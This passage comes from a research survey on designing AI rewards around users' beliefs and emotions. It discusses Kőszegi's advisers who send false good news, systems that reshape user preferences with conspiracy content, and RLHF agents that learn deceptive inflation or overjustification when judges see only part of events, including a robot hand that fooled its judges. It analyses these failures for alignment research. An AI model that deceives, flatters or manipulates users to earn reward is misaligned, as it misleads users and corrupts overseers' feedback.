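The resident in the example sees every move. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to observers who see only some of what happens. The agent still knows everything, including what the observer has seen, so it can calculate the observer's belief. The belief can also be about something that changes, such as the agent's next action, which lets the designer reward predictability at each step.

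In one of their mazes, the agent has three possible goals and the observer can see only one row of squares. The reward combines legibility with a small penalty for each move. Two other tasks reward the agent for making its next action or its next position easy to guess. The average totals were:

| Task | Observer-aware agent | Agent that ignores the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 |
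| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Predictable positions | −2.46 | −8.40 |

Lepers and colleagues emphasise the larger gains over a third agent, which occasionally makes mistakes and scored −6.76 on the first task. The agent in the table makes no mistakes, so it is the fairer comparison. Planning for the observer improved legibility by about 13% over that agent, and predictability by much more.

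Some of the behaviour was odd. The agent signalled that it was heading for the left goal by stepping into the leftmost visible square, disappearing and coming back several times before going on. Each appearance raised the modelled observer's belief in the left goal, but a person might well think the robot was broken. When the reward was for predictable actions alone, the agent never reached its goal. It kept trying to move down in a hidden corridor, and the observer model, whose estimate of the agent's position was wrong, kept predicting "down" correctly. A penalty for each move fixed this. No people took part in these experiments, so the results measure only how well the agent influenced the observer in its own model.

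### Suspense and surprise

In entertainment, the order in which the audience learns things matters as much as what it knows at the end. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define both feelings as functions of a path of beliefs. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the audience's probability for outcome $\theta$ at time $t$, then

$$\text{suspense}_t = u\Big(\mathbb{E}_t \sum_\theta \big(b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta)\big)^2\Big), \qquad \text{surprise}_t = u\Big(\sum_\theta \big(b_t(\theta) - b_{t-1}(\theta)\big)^2\Big).$$

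The function $u$ is increasing and concave, and the standard choice is the square root. Suspense is high when beliefs are about to change a lot, and surprise is high when they have just changed a lot.

Suppose that readers of a detective story think that the butler is guilty with probability 0.5, and that the next chapter will move this to 0.9 or 0.1. The two must be equally likely, since rational readers cannot expect their belief to rise or fall on average. Either way, the probabilities of guilt and innocence both change by 0.4, so suspense before the chapter and surprise after it are both

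$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.57.$$

If the belief rises to 0.9 and the last chapter reveals the truth, the two measures come apart:

| Last chapter | Probability | Suspense before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The butler did it | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| The butler is innocent | 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.27 |

The two chapters together provide 0.99 of suspense and, on average, 0.82 of surprise. A spoiler that revealed the truth at the start would provide 0.71 of each. The expected squared changes add up to 0.5 however the information arrives, but because of the square root, several moderate changes produce a higher total than one large one. Suspense is highest when the 0.5 is divided equally between the chapters, which means moving the belief to about 0.85 or 0.15 first.

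Surprise depends only on the beliefs the audience has actually held, so an agent could calculate it from the history. Suspense also depends on what might have happened next, and therefore on the author's plan. But an author who wants to surprise readers of a murder mystery will always prefer to reveal that the butler is innocent once they are 90% sure he is guilty. Readers who know this will ignore the clues, and their beliefs won't change until the end. Ely and colleagues therefore assume that the author can commit to a plan under which most books end as expected. They show that maximising surprise requires this commitment, while maximising suspense does not.

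The economists model the audience as an ideal Bayesian and use changes in its beliefs as a stand-in for the feeling. In tennis, for example, they estimated each player's chance of winning from the score and from how often servers win a point, without asking any spectators.

Others have tested the definitions on people. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that the suspense formula helped explain people's feelings in a game based on blackjack. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, analysed television audiences for English Premier League football over nearly 50,000 minutes of play. Suspense, surprise and "shock" (the difference between the chances of each result before the match and now) all helped explain audience size. Viewers thus seem to react both to a fixed reference point and to one that updates during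 play.

The formulas ignore which outcome the audience hopes for. Ely and colleagues allow for a separate utility from the outcome, but it does not change the best way to reveal information. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, propose a model in which the audience's preferred outcome does change it. People enjoy good news and dislike bad news, but news twice as large has less than twice the effect. If the effect is the square root of the change in belief, a rise of 0.5 has an effect of 0.71 when it comes all at once and 1 when it comes in two equal steps. A fall hurts more in two steps for the same reason. In one of their examples, a man phones a quarantined relative every day because each healthy day is good news. In another, a job applicant blocks the employer's emails until Friday because each day without word would be bad news.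 A designer who used the suspense formula would give both of them news gradually.

A designer can also use suspense to hold an audience's attention. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Attention Capture* (2022) models an audience that enjoys suspense but dislikes waiting. The audience's feelings constrain the designer, who must offer just enough suspense to keep people watching.

### Training on a simulated user's emotions

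In conversation, it is much harder to write a formula for what the user feels. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to play the user and report the feelings. The simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, writes down its "inner thoughts" and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then answers according to its new mood. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to 0 or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

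Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 situations such as academic stress and quarrels. Its average score on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The leading model on the benchmark at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Other abilities changed little, with the model's score going from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 26.7 to 28.0 on a programming test. In small talk, which was not part of the training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, still well below Gemini's 83.3.

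Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score comes with explicit reasoning. Readers can check whether the reasoning fits the character, but there is no real feeling to compare it with. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in training and testing, so the rise to 79.2 shows that the trained model got much better at pleasing this simulated user. The score's strong correlation with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships is some evidence that it measures more than that.

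The choice of simulated user makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues created a more demanding one that revealed less about its feelings and needs and accepted 33% of the model's strategies for helping, compared with 52% for the standard user. They trained models with each user and tested them with both. Some of the models had to write out their thoughts before replying:

| Simulated user in training | Writes thoughts first | Score with standard user | Score with demanding user |
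|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the demanding simulated user gave worse results, even when the model was then tested with that same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. So a developer who chose the simulator that gave the best training results would choose the more open and accepting one, whether or not real users are like that.

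Training also changed the model's style from offering solutions to showing empathy. This suits someone who wants comfort, but a user whose parcel is missing may prefer a model that finds it. The reward would reflect that preference only if the simulated user cared enough about finding the parcel.

### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

A recommender system usually records only what its users do. Someone may click on an article because of its headline and regret it afterwards. *MTRec* (2025) tries to recover the user's hidden satisfaction, which it calls the "mental reward", from behaviour. It treats the user as the agent in an MDP. The state consists of the user's history and the item on display, and the actions are positive or negative responses, such as clicking or skipping. *MTRec* assumes that users choose to maximise their satisfaction over time. It then uses inverse reinforcement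 learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to find the satisfaction that would explain their choices.

The basic formula is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the response to the user, and the second term is the part of that value that comes later. *MTRec* estimates a whole distribution of satisfaction instead of a single number, because the same item can please a user more on some days than on others. The recommender then trains on the inferred satisfaction as well as on clicks.

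The assumption that users maximise satisfaction causes a problem in the case that motivates the method. Suppose that users click on each of two articles 80% of the time. In this model, clicking must then be worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than skipping in the long run. The first article has no effect on later satisfaction, so its immediate satisfaction is 1.39. The second disappoints users, which lowers the value of what comes later by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives it an immediate satisfaction of 1.39 + 0.9 = 2.29. The disappointing article scores higher because, under the assumption, users foresaw the disappointment and clicked anyway, so they must have enjoyed the article more. The method can still learn from their regret if they then avoid similar headlines, since that lowers the inferred satisfaction from clicking on the next one.

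In a simulated online shop, the inferred rewards raised the click rate of one recommender from 0.54 to 0.68 and of another from 0.71 to 0.91. In a seven-day experiment on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, average viewing time rose by about 7%.

It is less clear that the users were more satisfied, because the researchers had no direct reports of satisfaction to compare with their estimates. Estimated satisfaction was low for many of the responses users gave. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had detected regretted clicks, but errors in the model could produce the same pattern. The online test measured viewing time, which is also behaviour. People may watch longer because they enjoy the videos more or because they find it harder to stop, and a model that assumes people always do what satisfies them most cannot distinguish these two explanations.

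## The case for rewarding outcomes instead of beliefs

Critics of rewards for beliefs and feelings mostly accept that both matter, but object that a system can earn such a reward by changing what the user believes instead of improving the things those beliefs are about. A courier that earns 10 for each parcel, whatever the user expected, can't increase its reward by changing the user's expectations.

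The objection is strongest when users cannot check the system's claims. The parcel user finds out by evening whether the parcel has come, but a saver who is told that a pension is safe, or a patient who is told that a lump is harmless, may not learn the truth for years, and in the meantime the system is rewarded for reassuring them.

### Gloomy and rosy forecasts

The direction of the incentive depends on which feelings the reward counts. If it counts disappointment, pessimistic forecasts increase the reward. In the parcel example, average satisfaction is $20p - 30q + 20pq$, where $p$ is the true chance of delivery and $q$ is the expected chance, so lowering $q$ raises average satisfaction.

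Rosy forecasts become attractive if the reward also counts the pleasure of looking forward to the parcel. Let that pleasure be $a$ times the expected value, $10q$. The average reward then changes with $q$ at the rate

$$10a + 20p - 30,$$

so raising the user's hopes pays if $a$ is above $3 - 2p$. At even odds, the best forecast is "no chance" if $a$ is below 2 and "certain" if it is above 2. With a weight of exactly 2, the system should promise delivery whenever the true chance exceeds 50% and rule it out whenever the chance is lower. Users with a 60% chance and users with a 95% chance would both hear that the parcel is certain to come.

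*Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment* studies a person who faces both pressures and chooses how optimistic to be. With more complex utilities than the parcel user's, the two pressures can balance at a moderate level of hope, but nothing makes that level match the true odds. A system that controls when the user's expectations change may not have to compromise. If disappointment depends only on the user's latest expectation, the system can promise delivery all week and withdraw the promise just before the van arrives.

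### A trusted adviser

Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency* (2006), shows that the problem does not require a selfish or careless system. In his model, an adviser knows the state of the world, $s$, and a user does not. The user hears a message, forms beliefs $\mu$ about the state and chooses an action $t$. The user's total utility is

$$U(\mu, s, t) = w \int h(s', t)\, d\mu(s') + (1-w)\, h(s,t),$$

where $h$ is "physical utility", the worth of what actually happens. The first term is anticipatory utility, the physical utility that the user now expects, and $w$ is its weight, between 0 and 1. The adviser wants to maximise exactly the same $U$.

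One of Kőszegi's examples is a blood sugar test. A patient with a healthy result can carry on as before, while a patient with a high one should change their habits. Give the two results equal probability and the following physical utilities:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0 |
| Change habits | 7 | 2 |

If the doctor always reports honestly, the patient expects and gets 10 in the good state and 2 in the bad state. Physical and anticipatory utility both average 6.

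Now suppose the result is bad and the patient trusts the doctor. An honest report gives a total utility of 2. After a false report of good news, the patient expects 10, carries on and gets 0, so total utility is $10w$. The false report therefore gives higher total utility whenever $w$ is above 0.2.

A patient who understands the doctor's motives will discount the good news. If the doctor reports good news every time, the report provides no information. The patient still keeps the same habits, because that is worth 5 on average and changing them is worth 4.5. Physical utility has fallen from 6 to 5, and so has anticipatory utility, since the patient now expects 5.

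The decline is gradual for weights between 0.2 and 0.4. False reports make good news less believable, and the doctor stops adding them once they are worth no more than the truth. In equilibrium the doctor misreports a share $5w - 1$ of bad results, and average utility is $7 - 5w$. With $w = 0.3$, half of the patients with bad results hear good news. Anyone who hears good news believes it with probability two thirds and expects 6.7, while average utility is 5.5. At weights of 0.4 and above, every patient hears good news.

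In Kőszegi's full model, which has a continuous range of states, the adviser can convey only a recommended action, and recommends the action associated with bad news too rarely. For example, a doctor might recommend fighting an advanced cancer to give the patient some hope, even though the treatment does more harm than good.

### Why shared goals do not help

The doctor wants what the patient wants, and a designer who gave an AI adviser the patient's own utility function would get the same result. But if patients interpret reports correctly, their beliefs cannot be too hopeful on average. Their average anticipatory utility then equals their average physical utility, so the only way to improve their feelings overall is to improve their health.

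But the doctor chooses each report separately, when the patient's way of interpreting it is already fixed. A false report comforts the patient who hears it but makes good news less convincing to all the others. Kőszegi calls this an informational externality. Personal equilibrium has a similar problem, because a choice that is best given fixed expectations can be part of a bad plan.

A doctor who cared only about physical utility would report honestly and leave patients healthier and more hopeful on average. Within the model, this is a clear argument for rewarding outcomes. Patients with stronger feelings even end up feeling worse, because a higher $w$ makes the doctor's reports less reliable.

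The argument changes if patients are naive and take every report at face value. A doctor who always reports good news then gives them an anticipatory utility of 10 and an average physical utility of 5, for a total of $5 + 5w$. This exceeds the honest total of 6 whenever $w$ is greater than 0.2, so under this reward function the doctor should lie. Kőszegi finds that naive people have higher total utility than sophisticated ones. Unless someone thinks comfort is valuable even when it is false, they have to conclude that the reward function leaves out something they care about.

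The distortion is smaller in some situations. If carrying on in the bad state did 6 units of harm instead of 2, a doctor with $w = 0.4$ would report honestly, because a false report would be worth only $4 - 2.4 = 1.6$. Kőszegi proves more generally that the adviser behaves almost optimally when mistakes of this kind are extremely harmful. The adviser also has no reason to lie if things can turn out equally well in every state, as in a power cut that engineers will soon repair whatever caused it. The adviser is most tempted to lie when the news is upsetting and acting on a false version of it does only moderate harm.

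### Commitment and proof

If the doctor could publicly commit to honest reports, average utility would return to 6. Kőszegi suggests that professional norms partly serve as such a commitment, but they work badly where nobody can describe in advance when each action is right, and people often consult experts in those cases.

Software may be easier to bind to a policy than a doctor, because a developer can fix the policy before deployment. But training does not automatically provide this benefit. If training scores each reply by its effect on a user whose trust never changes, the model is in the same position as a doctor with naive patients. Training on a simulated user's emotions could have this fault, because the simulated user does not become more sceptical as the model learns to please it.

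An adviser who cannot commit to honesty may do better by committing to a single action. Suppose changing habits in the good state is worth 9 instead of 7, and the adviser acts on the patient's behalf. An adviser with $w = 0.4$ always carries on, because changing habits would reveal bad news, and the average outcome is 5. An adviser committed to changing habits every time would average 5.5 without using the test result. If the patient chose instead, they would have some protection, because they would stop following good reports if the adviser misreported more than half of the bad results.

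Kőszegi's own example is an army that defends a city it should abandon, because a withdrawal would reveal its weakness. The soldiers guess why it stays, so morale suffers anyway. He also argues that the US Department of Homeland Security kept its terrorism threat level high partly because a truly informative warning would have frightened people so much that officials would have issued it too rarely.

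Another remedy is to let the adviser prove what they say. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) analyses how much an expert should tell someone whose utility depends on their beliefs, and Kőszegi extends its result on full disclosure. If the adviser always knows the state and can prove it, hiding bad news is pointless. The adviser would reveal the best news, so silence would imply that the news was worse. The adviser would then reveal the best of the remaining news, and so on until only the worst possible news was left.

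This reasoning fails if the adviser might not know the state and cannot prove ignorance. Suppose a patient has no decision to make and a future worth 10 or 2 with equal probability. The doctor has an 80% chance of learning which. If the doctor reveals good news and withholds bad news, a patient who hears nothing infers a one-in-six chance that the future is worth 10. The patient then expects 3.3, instead of the 2 they would expect after hearing bad news, so withholding bad news is kinder than revealing it.

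If the patient has a choice to make, the adviser may also reveal very bad news to prevent a serious mistake. In one type of equilibrium, the adviser reveals good news and terrible news but withholds mediocre news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested voluntary disclosure in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, so being able to prove information is not enough to make people disclose all of it.

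### When the system can change the judge

Kőszegi's patient may hold false beliefs, but their underlying preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues consider systems that can change a person's preferences as well. Their dynamic-reward MDP has states $S$, actions $A$, a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states and a separate reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ for each cognitive state $\theta$. The transition function

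$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets the system's action change the cognitive state along with the world. Each version of the person can judge every event, including events that happen to another version.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives 10 to doing nothing and −100 to the theories. Once he believes them, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to the theories. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

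| Who judges | Do nothing | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem "normatively ambiguous", since a designer has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can say which policy is optimal. They compare eight ways of deciding:

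| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Accepts early objections in order to create someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions the person would probably have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted changes |
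| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that their cognitive state develops as it would have without the system | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Takes quick gains that do harm later |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer trusts | Depends on the designer's choice, and can still push the person away from that version |
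| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than under inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The initial objective uses only the user's first preferences, so it gives no credit for satisfying preferences the user develops later. However, a therapy chatbot with this objective might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

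The initial objective can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that serves his ambition encourages him to write, and he comes to hate writing. He then values every further step as a poet at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

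Planning over a shorter period does not reliably stop a system from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues prove that if an irreversible change in the person leads to a higher average reward in the long run, a system with the real-time objective will bring it about once it plans far enough ahead. But a system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and disappoints users only later. In one constructed example, influencing the person is optimal for planning periods of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

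ParetoUD avoids harm by the standards of every version of a person, but this is a strict requirement. Bob's two selves disagree about everything the system can do, so it must do nothing. ParetoUD would also stop a virtual trainer from nudging a tired woman, Diana, to exercise, because she hates the nudges when tired but is glad of them once energised. Many people would allow the nudges but not the conspiracy theories. Diana's example has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, though, so no rule based only on those can treat the two cases differently.

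By augmenting the state with $\theta$ and enough history, a designer can write any of these objectives as an ordinary reward, but still has to choose which one to write. Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

These results are a slightly less direct argument for rewarding outcomes than Kőszegi's. Somebody has to judge which outcomes are good, and if the user does, the system can still get more reward by changing the user's mind. Fixing the reward in advance protects against this, but it amounts to choosing the initial or the privileged objective.

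*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A parcel service might then have to deliver on time and give honest forecasts, whether or not a particular user likes them. If one user's preferences changed, the target would stay the same. The stakeholders may disagree, though, and a widely used system could influence them too.

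### When a recommendation becomes the reference point

A system can also change how people evaluate outcomes just by giving advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who combines private information with an algorithm's recommendation. The person and the designer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. But the recommendation becomes the person's reference point, so a mistake made against the algorithm's advice feels worse than the same mistake made by following it.

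A doctor might assign a loss of 1 to an unnecessary test and a loss of 4 to a missed illness. Without a reference point, the doctor should order a test if the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This threshold changes if the doctor takes an algorithm's recommendation as the reference point and counts losses relative to it double. If the algorithm recommends a test, a missed illness feels like a loss of 8, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. If it recommends against testing, an unnecessary test feels like a loss of 2, and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

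These probabilities already include what the recommendation reveals about the patient. A patient with a 15% chance of illness therefore gets an unwarranted test when the recommendation is to test, and a patient with a 30% chance misses a warranted one when the recommendation is not to test. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this excessive deference wastes the doctor's own knowledge and can make advice worse than no advice.

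A designer who cares about outcomes can remedy this by changing the advice. When the dependence is small and some technical conditions hold, the more people fear going against a recommendation, the less often the algorithm should give it. The algorithm can also answer "don't know" in borderline cases. If that answer creates no reference point, some policy with three possible answers does at least as well as either the doctor or the algorithm alone. Withholding a numerical risk score can help for the same reason, even though it removes information.

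McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks, and experiments in which people deferred more to an algorithm when they saw its advice before forming a view. These findings fit the model, but judges may also defer because they fear public criticism, and that explanation doesn't require a psychological reference point.

If the designer counts only patients' outcomes, the doctor's extra tests are a mistake, but if the designer also counts the doctor's discomfort in full, ordering them is the right choice given the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that in the second case the designer is also worse off when people reject the advice. A system with that goal could do better by recommending whatever the doctor already intended to do, which would spare the doctor discomfort but make the advice less useful.

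### What a reward for outcomes leaves out

Dread is unpleasant whether or not it changes anything else. Some people would rather have a stronger electric shock immediately than wait for a weaker one. A system that counted only the shock's strength would make them wait because it would score the weaker shock as better for them, and they would have good reason to disagree.

Feelings also affect outcomes. Kőszegi cites evidence that negative emotions make coronary heart disease more common, and that distress can stop patients from following advice or thinking clearly. A doctor who cared only about physical health would still have to consider how patients feel, and so would still be tempted to mislead them, but only when the comfort would improve their health.

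*Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2024) considers breast cancer screening, which many women delay because they are afraid of what they might learn. The doctor in the example wants only to maximise the patient's chance of ending up healthy, and can reveal information about how serious the disease would be without treatment. If fear would make the patient take the test, the doctor should warn them beforehand. If fear would keep them away, the doctor should promise to give them reassuring information if the result is bad.

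The reassurance works by giving the same message for good news and some bad news. Suppose patients think their illness is equally likely to be mild or serious. The doctor promises to call it mild whenever it is mild, and half the time when it is serious. Patients then hear "mild" 75% of the time, and two-thirds of those diagnoses are correct. They know this in advance and still find the prospect of a test easier to bear. But Chen notes that some of them become too optimistic and refuse treatment they need.

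Rewarding outcomes removes the incentive to comfort people for its own sake, but it does not guarantee honesty. Chen's doctor is rewarded only for outcomes and still does not tell the whole truth. The designer also still has to account for psychology, because a doctor with no model of dread would recommend the test without foreseeing that dread would keep the patient away.

### Counting only accurate beliefs

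An attractive compromise is to count only the feelings that the truth would justify. Carroll and colleagues mention a version in which the objective scores every event as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

In the blood sugar example, this removes the incentive to lie. If the doctor reports good news in the bad state, the patient feels as though the future were worth 10, but the reward uses 0, the value a correctly informed patient would expect after carrying on. An honest report earns 2, so the doctor is honest whatever the value of $w$.

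However, the reward is now $w\,h(s,t) + (1-w)\,h(s,t)$, which simplifies to $h(s,t)$. When anticipation is the expected outcome, counting only accurate anticipation is the same as rewarding outcomes. The compromise does differ from rewarding outcomes for other feelings, such as disappointment. A parcel user who knows the true odds can still be disappointed, and prefers no service to an occasional one. A courier that could deliver only a quarter of the time would therefore do better to cancel the service, but it would have no reason to lie about the odds.

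If a reward function ignores feelings that rest on false beliefs, a system could escape a penalty by deceiving the user. Suppose the dread caused by a true diagnosis scores −5 and feelings based on false beliefs score 0. The system then scores 5 points higher by lying. To prevent this, the reward must include the dread that a correctly informed person would feel, even if the actual person feels none.

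"Accurate" can also mean either that a belief fits the user's own evidence or that it fits the system's. A patient who has not seen a test result may reasonably put the chance of illness at 50%, while the system knows that the result is positive. If the belief only has to fit the patient's evidence, the system can keep quiet whenever ignorance is more pleasant, like the doctor who withholds bad news. If it has to fit the system's evidence, the reward includes a penalty for dread the patient has avoided by choosing not to look, so the system would have no reason to respect that choice.

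Correcting a person's beliefs would also resolve only some of the conflicts between what they want at different times. If the theories Bob reads are false, a correctly informed Bob would presumably reject them, and the conspiracy theorist's reward function would no longer apply. But the reluctant poet and the tired woman need not be wrong about anything, and no fact determines which of their conflicting preferences is correct. Carroll and colleagues add that existing methods for learning rewards from people do not cleanly separate beliefs from preferences, so a designer might not know what to correct.

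Before either they or the system knows whether the news is good, people could also decide how much they want to be told. A patient in Kőszegi's model would choose honest reports, which yield 6 instead of 5. A patient whose dread is out of proportion to the danger might ask the doctor to speak only if something can still be done. The system would have to keep to this agreement after it learned the result, when comforting the patient might earn more reward.

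## What human feedback reveals when judges have mistaken beliefs

Rewarding a system for outcomes requires knowing which outcomes people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers this from judges' choices between examples of behaviour. Each choice depends on both what the judge wants and what the judge believes, but the training data record only the choice. For example, a judge may prefer an early delivery in which the courier dropped the parcel, either because the judge doesn't mind or because the judge doesn't know it was dropped.

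*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The judges watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They meant to approve of grasping, but the procedure rewarded the hand for being in the right place on the screen.

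### Judges who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an agent that sees everything and a judge who does not. If the course of events is $s$, the judge sees only $O(s)$. From this the judge forms a belief $B$ about what happened and scores the return they believe occurred:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s'),$$

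where $G$ is the true return by the judge's own standards. Judges usually choose the example with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is large. Standard training assumes that they saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$, and the agent learns to do what looks best.

Averaged over the events that a policy produces, the believed return is

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-,$$

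where $J$ is the true average return, $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ is the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the judge overestimates the policy more than the reference policy, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the judge underestimates the policy less than the reference policy, but it is really worse.

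Suppose a courier can take a careful route or a fast one. Careful deliveries arrive in the evening, always intact, and are worth 6. Fast deliveries arrive at noon and are worth 10 if the parcel is intact and −10 if it is damaged, which happens half the time. The judge sees when a parcel arrives but not whether it is intact, and believes that 90% of noon parcels are. The judge therefore scores a noon delivery at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

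In a second example, a delivery is worth 10, but the judge cannot tell whether it happened unless the courier sends a long report. Without a report, the judge puts the chance that it happened at 40% and gives a score of 4. Reading the report reduces the value to the user by 3.

| Courier's policy | True return | Believed return | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
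| Careful route | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast route | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Delivery without a report | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Delivery with a long report | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Training leads the courier to choose the fast route, which is deceptive inflation, and the long report, which is overjustification. "Deceptive" does not imply intent, since the courier only has to learn which behaviour wins approval. The fast route wins because the judge has too much trust, and the careful route would win if the judge thought fewer than 80% of noon parcels were intact. The long report wins because the judge has too little trust, and the courier would skip it if the judge were more than 70% sure of an unreported delivery.

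Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge. It compares a policy that looks best but is not truly best with one that is truly best but does not look best. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation for $J_{\text{obs}}$, because a policy with a lower true return but a higher believed return must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate. The theorem does not bound the size of the loss, which could be trivial.

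The problem would disappear if the judge knew the courier's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. That judge would expect half the noon parcels to be damaged and would score them at 0 on average, without opening a box. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, because judges rarely know the policy they are helping to train.

### Correcting for a known belief

If the training procedure knew that the judge believes 90% of noon parcels to be intact, it could read the score of 8 as an equation:

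$$0.9\,G(\text{intact}) + 0.1\,G(\text{damaged}) = 8.$$

The true values of 10 and −10 satisfy this equation, but so do 8 and 8, or 0 and 80. An agent that used the last pair would try to break parcels. More scores for closed boxes would not help, because they would all give the same equation. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity". It consists of every change to the return that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge sees.

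A different kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. If the judge also sees an open box with a damaged parcel and scores it at −10, an intact parcel must be worth (8 + 1) / 0.9 = 10. Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. For example, assuming a belief of 85% instead of 90% would raise the inferred value of an intact parcel from 10 to 11.2.

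Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases in which an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three. The fourth failed because of ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The procedure was given the simulated judge's exact beliefs, so these tests show only what is possible in the best case.

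### Beliefs about features

People do not hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe a judge's belief as a list of features and how strongly the judge thinks each is present. If $R_\omega$ is the value the judge places on feature $\omega$, the true return and the judge's score are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega,$$

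where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the feature's real strength in the course of events $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is the strength that the judge perceives in the observation $o$. Judges can get $\epsilon$ wrong even when they see everything, for instance because a mathematical proof is too hard for them to check.

One of Lang and Forré's examples is about judging computer code. It is simplified here to two features, whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. Suppose two programs both work and both have a flaw. The judge misses the flaw in the first program and gives it 4, but notices the flaw in the second and gives it −6. A standard procedure that could detect both flaws could not fit both scores, because the programs have the same features. Given what the judge noticed, it can infer that a working program is worth 4 and a flaw −10, and correct the first score to 4 − 10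 = −6.

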